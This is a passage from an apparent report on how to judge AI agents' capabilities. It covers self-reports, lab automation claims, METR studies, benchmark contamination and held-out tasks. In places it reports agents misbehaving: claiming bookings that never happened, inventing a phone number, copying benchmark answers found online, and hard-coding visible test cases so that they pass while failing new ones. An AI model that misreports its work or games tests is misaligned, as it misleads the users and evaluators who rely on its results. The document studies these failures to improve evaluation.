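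Mestre suspects that Claude did not find the repeats independently, mainly because the findings overlap closely, down to the use of the same 2022 experiment on viral RNA, and because he doubts that agents could have found such rare and inconspicuous repeats so quickly. The overlap is weak evidence of copying, since two groups that study the same viruses in public databases should find the same repeats, and Mestre says that coincidences happen. The speed is less surprising in a search that used 950 agents and covered more than 200,000 enzymes, although the agent still had to recognise the pattern. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

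The New York Times reviewed messages and other documents from Mestre, which seem to show that he used Claude extensively in his research. They support his claim that he shared the findings but can't show what happened to the findings afterwards. The best evidence of that would be Anthropic training records that an outsider could audit. The agents' full logs would also help by showing whether an agent reached the repeats by working through the sequences or went to them unusually directly. Zimmer reports that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but did not describe their exact prompts, so outsiders can't yet judge how high-level the direction was.

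Anthropic could also repeat the search with a version of Claude trained before Mestre's group shared its findings about the repeats. If that version also found the repeats, his data would not have been necessary. A failure would not settle the dispute, because an older model might be less capable.

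## Self-reports by agents, developers and users

A self-report is an account of an agent's performance given by the agent itself, its developer or someone who used it. For example, most of the public evidence about how Claude found the enzyme system came from Anthropic, which had announced the discovery and held the logs. Agents, developers and users often know things that outsiders don't, but they can be wrong without lying. An agent may not have checked the results of its actions. A developer chooses what to count, and a user has to guess how the work would have gone without the agent.

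### The agent's message and the state of the database

An agent can report at the end of a run that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The airline's server may have timed out after the agent pressed the button, or the agent may have skipped the payment step and then written the message that usually follows a booking.

A tester can find out whether an agent booked a flight by querying the database. She looks for a reservation with the right passenger, flight and date, and for changes the customer didn't want, such as a second ticket. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, which checks a site's internal records to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page can appear without one.

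If an agent reports success nearly every time, its report is weak evidence that it succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent claims success after 98% of the bookings it completes and 90% of those it fails to complete. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. If half of its bookings go through, a claim of success raises the probability that a booking went through from 50% to 52%. An admission of failure is much stronger evidence, because the agent admits failure after 10% of failed bookings and only 2% of completed ones. The likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the probability of failure from 50% to 83%. A user of this agent should therefore check its claims of success, but can believe it when it admits failure.

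Some work can't be checked by looking up a record. For example, no database shows whether a research conclusion is sound. An outcome can also be correct even when the agent took a bad step to reach it. The agent in CRUX #1 invented a phone number, which the evaluators found only in the logs.

### Agents' forecasts of success

Testers can also ask an agent how likely it is to succeed and compare its answers with the results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents before, during and after each task, and found them overconfident throughout. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time.

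A forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that tasks given a 77% chance of success succeed about 77% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every language model they tested was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance. The models' forecasts could therefore help a user decide which jobs to check first, but not estimate how many will fail.

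Overconfidence matters most when an agent decides for itself whether to take on a job. If a job earns $100 when the agent succeeds and costs $100 when it fails, an agent that believes it has a 77% chance of success expects to gain $54 on average and accepts. If its true chance is 22%, it loses $56 on average. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the poor decisions came from the estimates. After failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, but others did not.

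Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' forecasts before a task tended to distinguish success from failure better than their reviews afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. An agent that reviews its own work may just be rereading the reasoning that caused its mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated answers when they told agents to look for bugs.

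Both studies predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may judge themselves better. A user can also correct for a stable bias. If an agent's past forecasts of 77% came true 22% of the time, she can read the next 77% as 22%. But she needs a record of checked outcomes, and the correction may stop working when the developer changes the model.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure comes from a prototype index that uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI can do large portions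 of a task under close direction. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records.

Anthropic said that Claude had not reached AL5 in any area it measured. It put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above. That total includes the 26% that Claude leads, so roughly two thirds of the work is at AL3. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which makes it easy to miss that the second figure includes the first.

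The messages behind the ratings are private, so outsiders can't rate them again. Even if every rating is right, the 26% measures only who does the work, not how good the work is or how much faster research goes. The share could also reach 26% without agents taking over any work from people. If people do 100 units of work, and agents then lead 35 more that nobody would have bothered with before, agents lead 35 of 135 units, or 26%, while people still do 100.

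Anthropic's use of its own models as raters adds another doubt. They may rate work by similar models too highly, or rely on an agent's summary of its work without checking it, which would carry the agent's self-report into the developer's. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. To check the ratings, people could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings. The rise since February is meaningful only if the same rater, with the same instructions, judged both months. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators internal access so that they can monitor such figures.

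### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI had announced the goal a year earlier, which counts in its favour, but the wording appears to have softened. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of a report by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, describes the planned intern as autonomous and able to tackle such tasks "independently", though that may be Heaven's wording and not OpenAI's. The difference matters because OpenAI also disclosed that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had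 involved at least one human intervention. Such frequent help is much more compatible with working under direction than with working independently.

The intervention figure is for tasks of at most one working day. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks that take several days probably need even more help. "At least one intervention" could mean anything from a reminder of where a file is to the idea that solved the problem.

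An automated classifier, itself an agent, judged whether the tasks had succeeded. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July, but it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain, the success rate among the clear cases is 67%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 80%. If agents' work became easier to classify over that period, the published rate could move without any change in the agents. OpenAI could narrow this range by having researchers judge a sample of the uncertain tasks.

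Much of the rest of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of model time a day at list prices, and agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Agents that run all night on a hopeless idea raise both figures. Researchers were also running more experiments each, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that this makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate. One of the more persuasive findings is that researchers were posting less in a main internal channel for asking colleagues for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken up the questions. Agents solving real problems would explain the fall, although people may also have become better at solving their own.

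### An outsider with inside access

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its November 2026 report estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not the share of work that Claude leads. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

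Anthropic had published its own figure of 1.7 times in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate on Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The two estimates are close, but they are not independent because both rest on Anthropic's data. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement in other work.

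Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models. The assessment is therefore better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but the public must still trust METR and the data Anthropic chose to supply.

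### Developers who felt faster

Users have less reason than developers to exaggerate, but when they do a task with an agent, they don't see how long it would have taken without one. METR's best-known study, from 2025, supplied that comparison. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the design. Sixteen experienced programmers, who had contributed to large open-source projects for years, listed real tasks they needed to do, from fixing bugs to adding features. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

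Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, so the measured result also depended partly on self-reports. But it is much easier to report accurately how long a task took than to judge how long it would otherwise have taken. METR avoided the need for that judgement by comparing two randomly chosen groups of tasks.

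Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that the researchers couldn't yet explain why the programmers misjudged the effect. One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared using a model to pressing a button with a 1% chance of solving everything, and found it more fun than the hard alternative. Enjoyment could make time seem to pass faster. The study measured only time, not code quality.

The slowdown is now a dated result, from 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they knew unusually well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already refers to new data on how AI accelerates software developers. As tools improve, new trials of this kind become more likely to understate the benefit, because programmers who expect AI to help a great deal may refuse to join a trial that forbids it on half their tasks, or may hold back the tasks on which they most want it. The lesson about perception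 doesn't depend on the 19% figure, because people who misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down could also misjudge the size of a real speedup.

### Twelve times as productive

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of perceived productivity among its employees, who both develop and use Claude. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

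Later figures were much larger. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its best guess, made with low confidence, is that AI sped up the staff's labour by a factor of about 1.55, and it suggests that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated these answers, which came partly from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and a gain for one person does not carry over to the whole company.

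Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how large that last difference can be. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a job by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If staff give half their work to Claude and had only that half in mind, a twelvefold gain there would speed up their work as a whole by 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85 times. Even an infinite gain on that half would only double the overall speed. The one-half share is invented, and research also depends on computing power, so the result is close to METR's estimate of twofold progress partly by luck. But the calculation shows that staff could honestly report a twelvefold gain on the work they give to Claude, even though 12 would be badly wrong as an estimate of the overall gain. Survey questions should specify whether they refer to a task, a working week or the company's progress.

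### Activity and finished output

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the shared program, usually after a review. The State of AI notes Anthropic's own caveat that lines of code measure quantity and that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing all this code has become the constraint.

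Thomas Kwa of METR has a more general reason for doubt. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and every piece of code needs its usual share of that other work. Then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise therefore means the old proportions no longer hold. Engineers may be writing code that was not worth the trouble before, such as a quick test of a minor idea, or they may be thinking less about each piece. Code of the first kind is useful, but worth much less per line. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

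Coding activity can also grow faster than finished output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's programmers write three times as much code with AI but release only 1.5 times as many programs. Each release then takes twice as much code as before. Some of the extra code may make each release better, which a count of releases would miss. But a company that reports only its coding activity may also be reporting a large increase in code, much of which never reaches its customers.

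### Why self-reports are still worth having

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up research inside a company. Measuring that requires access to the company, so outsiders currently rely mostly on what *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". For example, outsiders know only from OpenAI's report that its agents needed help with most of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

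That disclosure is also more credible than the claim it accompanied, because a company that wants to appear close to full automation has little reason to invent it. An agent's admission of failure is credible for the same reason. But a company's interest can be hard to identify. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in autumn 2026, and investors might welcome rapid progress. Readers of a risk report are more likely to be reassured by slow progress, so a modest figure in such a report is not more trustworthy because it is modest. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

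Some disclosures clearly put the developer at a disadvantage. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text (lower is better). On text held back from training, the figure had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. That disadvantage is a reason to take the figures seriously, although a company that believes it is ahead may not mind its rivals knowing.

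Anthropic cited a similar drawback as its reason for withholding evidence from METR's readers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster. His argument may be correct, but readers can't judge it without the withheld evidence.

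Developers can make their reports easier to check without giving up secrets. If they publish a definition in advance, they can't fit it to the result afterwards. It also helps if someone outside the company wrote the definition, as with the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures for this purpose, including the share of research spending that goes on capital, which accountants could check without reading employees' messages.

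OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, which leaves the amount of human input undefined. OpenAI still has time to specify how many interventions a task may include, how long the tasks must be and who will judge whether they succeeded.

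## Held-out tasks

Held-out tasks are test tasks that neither the developer nor the agent could use while the developer was building and tuning the system. They guard against tuning an agent to the tasks it will be judged on, which a developer can do even after defining success in advance. Suppose a flight-booking agent handles 80 of 100 requests correctly. If its developer had those requests for months, engineers may have fixed the agent one request at a time, and the 80% is weak evidence of how it will do with new customers. If the developer had never seen them, 80% is a fair estimate of how the agent will do on similar requests.

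### What testers withhold, and from whom

A tester can withhold a task's statement, answer, or grader from the people who train the model, the people who write the scaffold, or the agent during a run. Calling a task "held-out" means little unless the tester specifies what was withheld and from whom. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from public software projects, the agent sees a description of a fault but not the tests used to grade its repair. Its developer, however, can download those tests and the correct repairs.

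"Holdout" has a weaker meaning in some benchmarks. In *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) describes a "frozen holdout" of 68 workplace tasks, chosen after trials on six models and then fixed so that later results stay comparable. Freezing the tasks doesn't by itself keep developers from seeing them. Xiao warns that developers can overfit public agent tasks through the prompt, the harness, the choice of tools or the retry rules. Overfitting means fitting a system so closely to those tasks that it does worse on others, and Xiao does not claim to remove that risk.

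The main forms of test set, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Form | What protects the tasks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public test set | only the developer's restraint | the developer can train on the tasks or tune to them, and the agent can look them up |
| Tasks dated after training | the answers did not exist when the developer trained the model | the agent can find the answers online, and the next model may train on them |
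| Tasks held by a third party but sent to the developer's servers | the answers stay with the tester | the developer could store the statements and solve them |
| Fully private tasks | the tester runs the model on its own computers | few people can spot errors in the tasks |
| Tasks generated afresh for each test | nobody had them before | new tasks may follow an old pattern |

Most tests of commercial models can do no better than the middle row. The companies keep their models on their own servers, so a tester has to send each task to the company and trust its policy on storing it. A tester can run a fully private test if the developer has released the model for download.

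A program can easily generate fresh tasks by filling a template with random airports, dates and passengers, but an agent that has learned the template will pass them all. Unsolved problems have no answers to leak until somebody publishes a solution, as has since happened for some of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

The ranking also assumes that developers use each set equally often. A private set that a developer has tested on fifty times may give a worse estimate than a public set that the developer is using for the first time.

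### How far new tasks must differ

Withholding a task achieves little if the developer has a nearly identical one. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those available for development. They distinguish four levels of generality and check 33 agent benchmarks against them.

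| Intended generality | Flight example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of example | ordinary return tickets on one unchanging site | new examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task | booking flights even after sites change | examples of a different kind, such as a redesigned site | 4 of 10 |
| One domain | any job on the web | whole tasks, such as ordering groceries | 3 of 18 |
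| All domains | web work, programming and robotics | whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Kapoor and colleagues found that only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even when they counted holdouts that designers had only announced. Another 17 had no holdout of any kind and no stated plan for one. The classification involved some guesswork, since many designers had not made clear which level of generality they had in mind. That vagueness is a problem because readers can't tell whether a high score is meant to show ability on one website or on the web in general.

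The main example in "AI Agents That Matter" is STeP, an agent that led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, over ten percentage points more than the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, STeP found a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This procedure would fail if the site changed the format of its addresses. If each procedure independently has a 98% chance of still working after a redesign, a task that needs 20 of them has only about a 67% chance of succeeding.

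Kapoor and colleagues accept that this design suited STeP's purpose of combining procedures for tasks known in advance. It would be a mistake, though, to read 35.8% as the agent's success rate on web tasks in general. They hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because closing a shortcut once is easier than inspecting every agent for it. They also consider overfitting a more serious problem for agents than contamination, since a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent. In principle, a table of stored answers could score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

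### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a system's training data or in material it can look up. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from faults that programmers reported on GitHub and repairs that others posted. An AI company that collects public code for training can pick up the same repairs, either from the original projects or from a copy of the benchmark. A model trained on that code may then reproduce a repair from its training data instead of working it out.

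OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from an older set. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the correct repair and the tests, and GPT-5 then spent 15 turns trying to get the same details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone, and Claude recalled a programmer's comment word for word.

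These examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the problems. They don't show how much that exposure raised the models' scores, and OpenAI published no estimate. A model can also benefit from a repair that it has seen but can't recite, so a probe that elicits no recitation would not prove that the model had never seen the task.

The audit's other finding concerns the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

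- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One problem never mentions a function called `get_annotation`, but its tests fail any repair that lacks a function of that name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, but it chose those most likely to be flawed, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If an honest agent could solve none of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. The ceiling is approximate because OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so an honest agent might solve some of them, and the other 362 problems may also have flaws.

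Flawed tests can also help reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An agent without prior knowledge would rarely guess the name, so a pass on this problem is better evidence of memory than of skill at repairing code. However, GPT-5.2 could have learned the name from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark.

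OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for now. The same probe also found contamination there, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. For the longer term, OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately, which cost far more to produce.

### Answers found during the run

An agent with web access can copy an answer that its model never saw in training. It can search for a distinctive phrase from the task, find the benchmark's files or a discussion of the solution, and submit what it finds, much as some agents in the Princeton-led leaderboard study did on Hugging Face. The source may also be local, as when Google's operating-system agents found records of earlier runs that the team had forgotten to clear.

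Cutting off the web prevents most copying during a run, but it also removes a tool that agents have in ordinary use. A tester can keep web access if the answers are not online. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that it lets models search the web because the benchmark's problems are unpublished and reading mathematical papers is a legitimate way to solve them. Copying during a run is also easier to detect than contamination in training, because the log shows which pages the agent opened. The tester can then discard the run.

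### Tuning to the same test

A test can lose its value even if nobody sees the answers. A developer runs an agent on the test, changes a prompt, runs it again and keeps the change if the score rises. Sometimes the score rises by luck rather than because the agent improved, and the developer keeps those changes too.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of tasks of some kind, its score on n independent tasks has a standard error of

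√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, that is √(0.25/100), or 5 points. Suppose a developer tries 20 variants that are all equally good. The best of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the developer can expect to announce about 59% for an agent that succeeds half the time. The expected exaggeration, in points, depends on the number of variants and tasks:

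| Equally good variants tried | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

Real variants are seldom independent, since they mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the exaggeration for 20 variants on 100 tasks falls to about 6.6 points. The exaggeration can also be larger than the table shows, because a developer who studies the failures and fixes them one at a time gets much more information from the test than the score alone.

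The simplest remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and test once, at the end, on another. The chosen variant's expected score on 100 fresh tasks is then 50% again, no matter how many variants were tried. But fresh tasks take a lot of work to produce, and in 2015 researchers proposed two ways to reuse a test set more safely.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, place a program between the analyst and the held-out data. Whenever the analyst checks a result, the program compares the figure on the development data with the figure on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the development figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which the analyst needs new data. When Dwork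 and colleagues tested the program on data with random labels, where no method can really beat 50%, its answers stayed close to 50%, while ordinary reuse of a held-out set produced accuracies well above that.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard for public competitions that displays a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, a developer whose agent moves from 50% to 53% sees no change. This prevents developers from accumulating small lucky gains, though a lucky 59% would still be displayed.

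Both methods suit prediction problems with many thousands of examples better than they suit agents. Blum and Hardt's bound on the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples. For a benchmark of 100 expensive tasks, the bound is so loose that it is almost useless, and a fresh final test is better protection.

### Agents built by other agents

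*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores on visible and unseen tasks can diverge. It asked coding agents, called builders, to build other agents to specification. On ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, the builder started from scratch. It received two example cases and a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific papers. It could submit its work for scoring on those examples up to ten times. Wang and colleagues then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases. A language model scored the results from 0 to 100 against a rubric drawn from the requirement.

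GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 each attempted the ten tasks once in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. No Claude or Gemini model took part. Of the 50 builds, 11 ended development with a score of at least 90 on the examples. Pooled across models, the agents from those 11 builds averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

All 50 builds averaged 11.2, so the 39 with lower scores on the examples averaged about 11.6. A score above 90 on the examples did not indicate that an agent would do better on new cases, and a customer who had chosen agents by those scores would have gained nothing. Only 11 builds scored above 90, which is too few for a precise comparison.

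In one of the 11, for example, Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers business questions from databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for those requests. The script never called a language model. Its average score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 over ten submissions and ended at 96. On the held-out cases, which used other databases, all six runs failed, five of them within a hundredth of a second.

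Overfitting explains only part of the gap. The held-out cases were not only new but also deliberately covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. In 58% of the held-out runs with a log, the agent failed a basic check, nearly always because it stopped with an error or ran out of time. A customer would still be right to count all of these as failures, since the requirement had stated what the agent must do.

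Another part of the benchmark gives a cleaner comparison because Wang and colleagues drew the visible and held-out tasks from the same pool. On five tasks, the builders had to improve a working agent. Over 25 runs, the version selected for its score gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Luck explains part of the difference. Some visible sets had only ten tasks, and in 19 of the 25 runs the chosen version led the runner-up by at most one solved task. With ten tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the best of five equally good versions would score about 18 points above its true rate on average.

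In 14 of the 25 runs, the builders also fitted the agent to the visible tasks. On PinchBench, a benchmark of office work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added instructions for the visible task categories and used keywords to choose between them. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible tasks and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

The exact figures are less certain than the direction of the difference. For agents built from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol was both a builder and the judge, and scores varied widely between repeated builds. Its three attempts at one task scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ten building tasks with a different builder and a longer time limit, the agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on held-out cases, and they scored higher on the examples in all ten tasks.

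### Who had the FrontierMath problems

AgentSWE's builders never saw the held-out cases, but there was a dispute over what OpenAI had seen of FrontierMath. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. It is separate from the later set of Erdős conjectures. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

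Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the arrangement the following month. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI was still finalising that set. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

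OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and denied using them to guide o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI had also had little time to exploit the data, since work on the benchmark had begun only that autumn.

An agreement not to train on the problems does not prevent a company from running each new version of a model on them and choosing the version that scores best. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. But OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems that outsiders believed no developer could see, so for its models the benchmark was closer to a public test set. Other companies did not have this access, which made comparisons between their models and OpenAI's harder to trust.

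Later results weakly suggest that OpenAI's access to problems did not help much. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%) at least once in two attempts. If access had helped much, GPT-5 Pro should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. The numbers are small, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and GPT-5 Pro is a different model from o3, so this is only mild evidence about o3's disputed score.

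Keeping test problems secret can make their errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. If the problems had been public, outside mathematicians might have noticed many of these errors sooner. But SWE-bench Verified also had serious flaws even though it was public throughout, so publishing problems doesn't guarantee a sound benchmark. As a compromise, Epoch AI publishes 12 of the 338 remaining problems, and it states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the rest.

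### Practice on similar tasks

Keeping a test completely secret doesn't stop developers from training on similar tasks, and advocates of open-world evaluations give this as one reason to distrust benchmarks. A developer that knows a benchmark covers flight changes can write ten thousand practice requests, train an agent on them, and then do well on the held-out requests even if none have leaked. If the score reflects only that practice, keeping the tasks secret has not made it good evidence of capability.

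Training an agent on the same kind of task as the held-out test matters for some claims but not others. If an airline wants an agent to change flights, it doesn't matter that the agent was trained on changing flights, because the held-out score still estimates how often it will succeed on new requests. The same score is much weaker evidence that the agent is good at office work or at following complicated rules, because the training may have raised the score without improving anything else. Such training can also make comparisons misleading. An agent trained for a benchmark may outscore one that wasn't, but do worse on work that neither was trained for.

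The objection therefore limits what a held-out score can support. To test a broader claim, a tester could work up through the levels of generality, trying the agent on new requests to the same airline, then other airlines' sites, then train tickets, then a job such as disputing a hotel bill. If success falls only from 80% to 74%, the practice seems to have built a fairly general skill. If it falls to 30% as soon as the agent leaves airlines, the first score was accurate only for airlines.

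A held-out test requires tasks that the agent was not trained on, and usually only the developer knows what went into training. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing new tasks after the developer releases the model, without announcing them. This protects against training aimed at the test, but not against a developer that has already trained the agent on nearly every common kind of office work. Such broad training is hardly a defect for a customer who needs common work done, but it matters more to someone who wants to predict how the agent will handle a job that no developer has trained for, such as an original research question.

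## Whether a passing score reflects the ability tested

An agent can pass a task that nobody trained it for and still lack the ability the task was designed to test. The task may have an easier solution than its designers intended, or the grader may accept wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives designers a checklist based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent solved the task.

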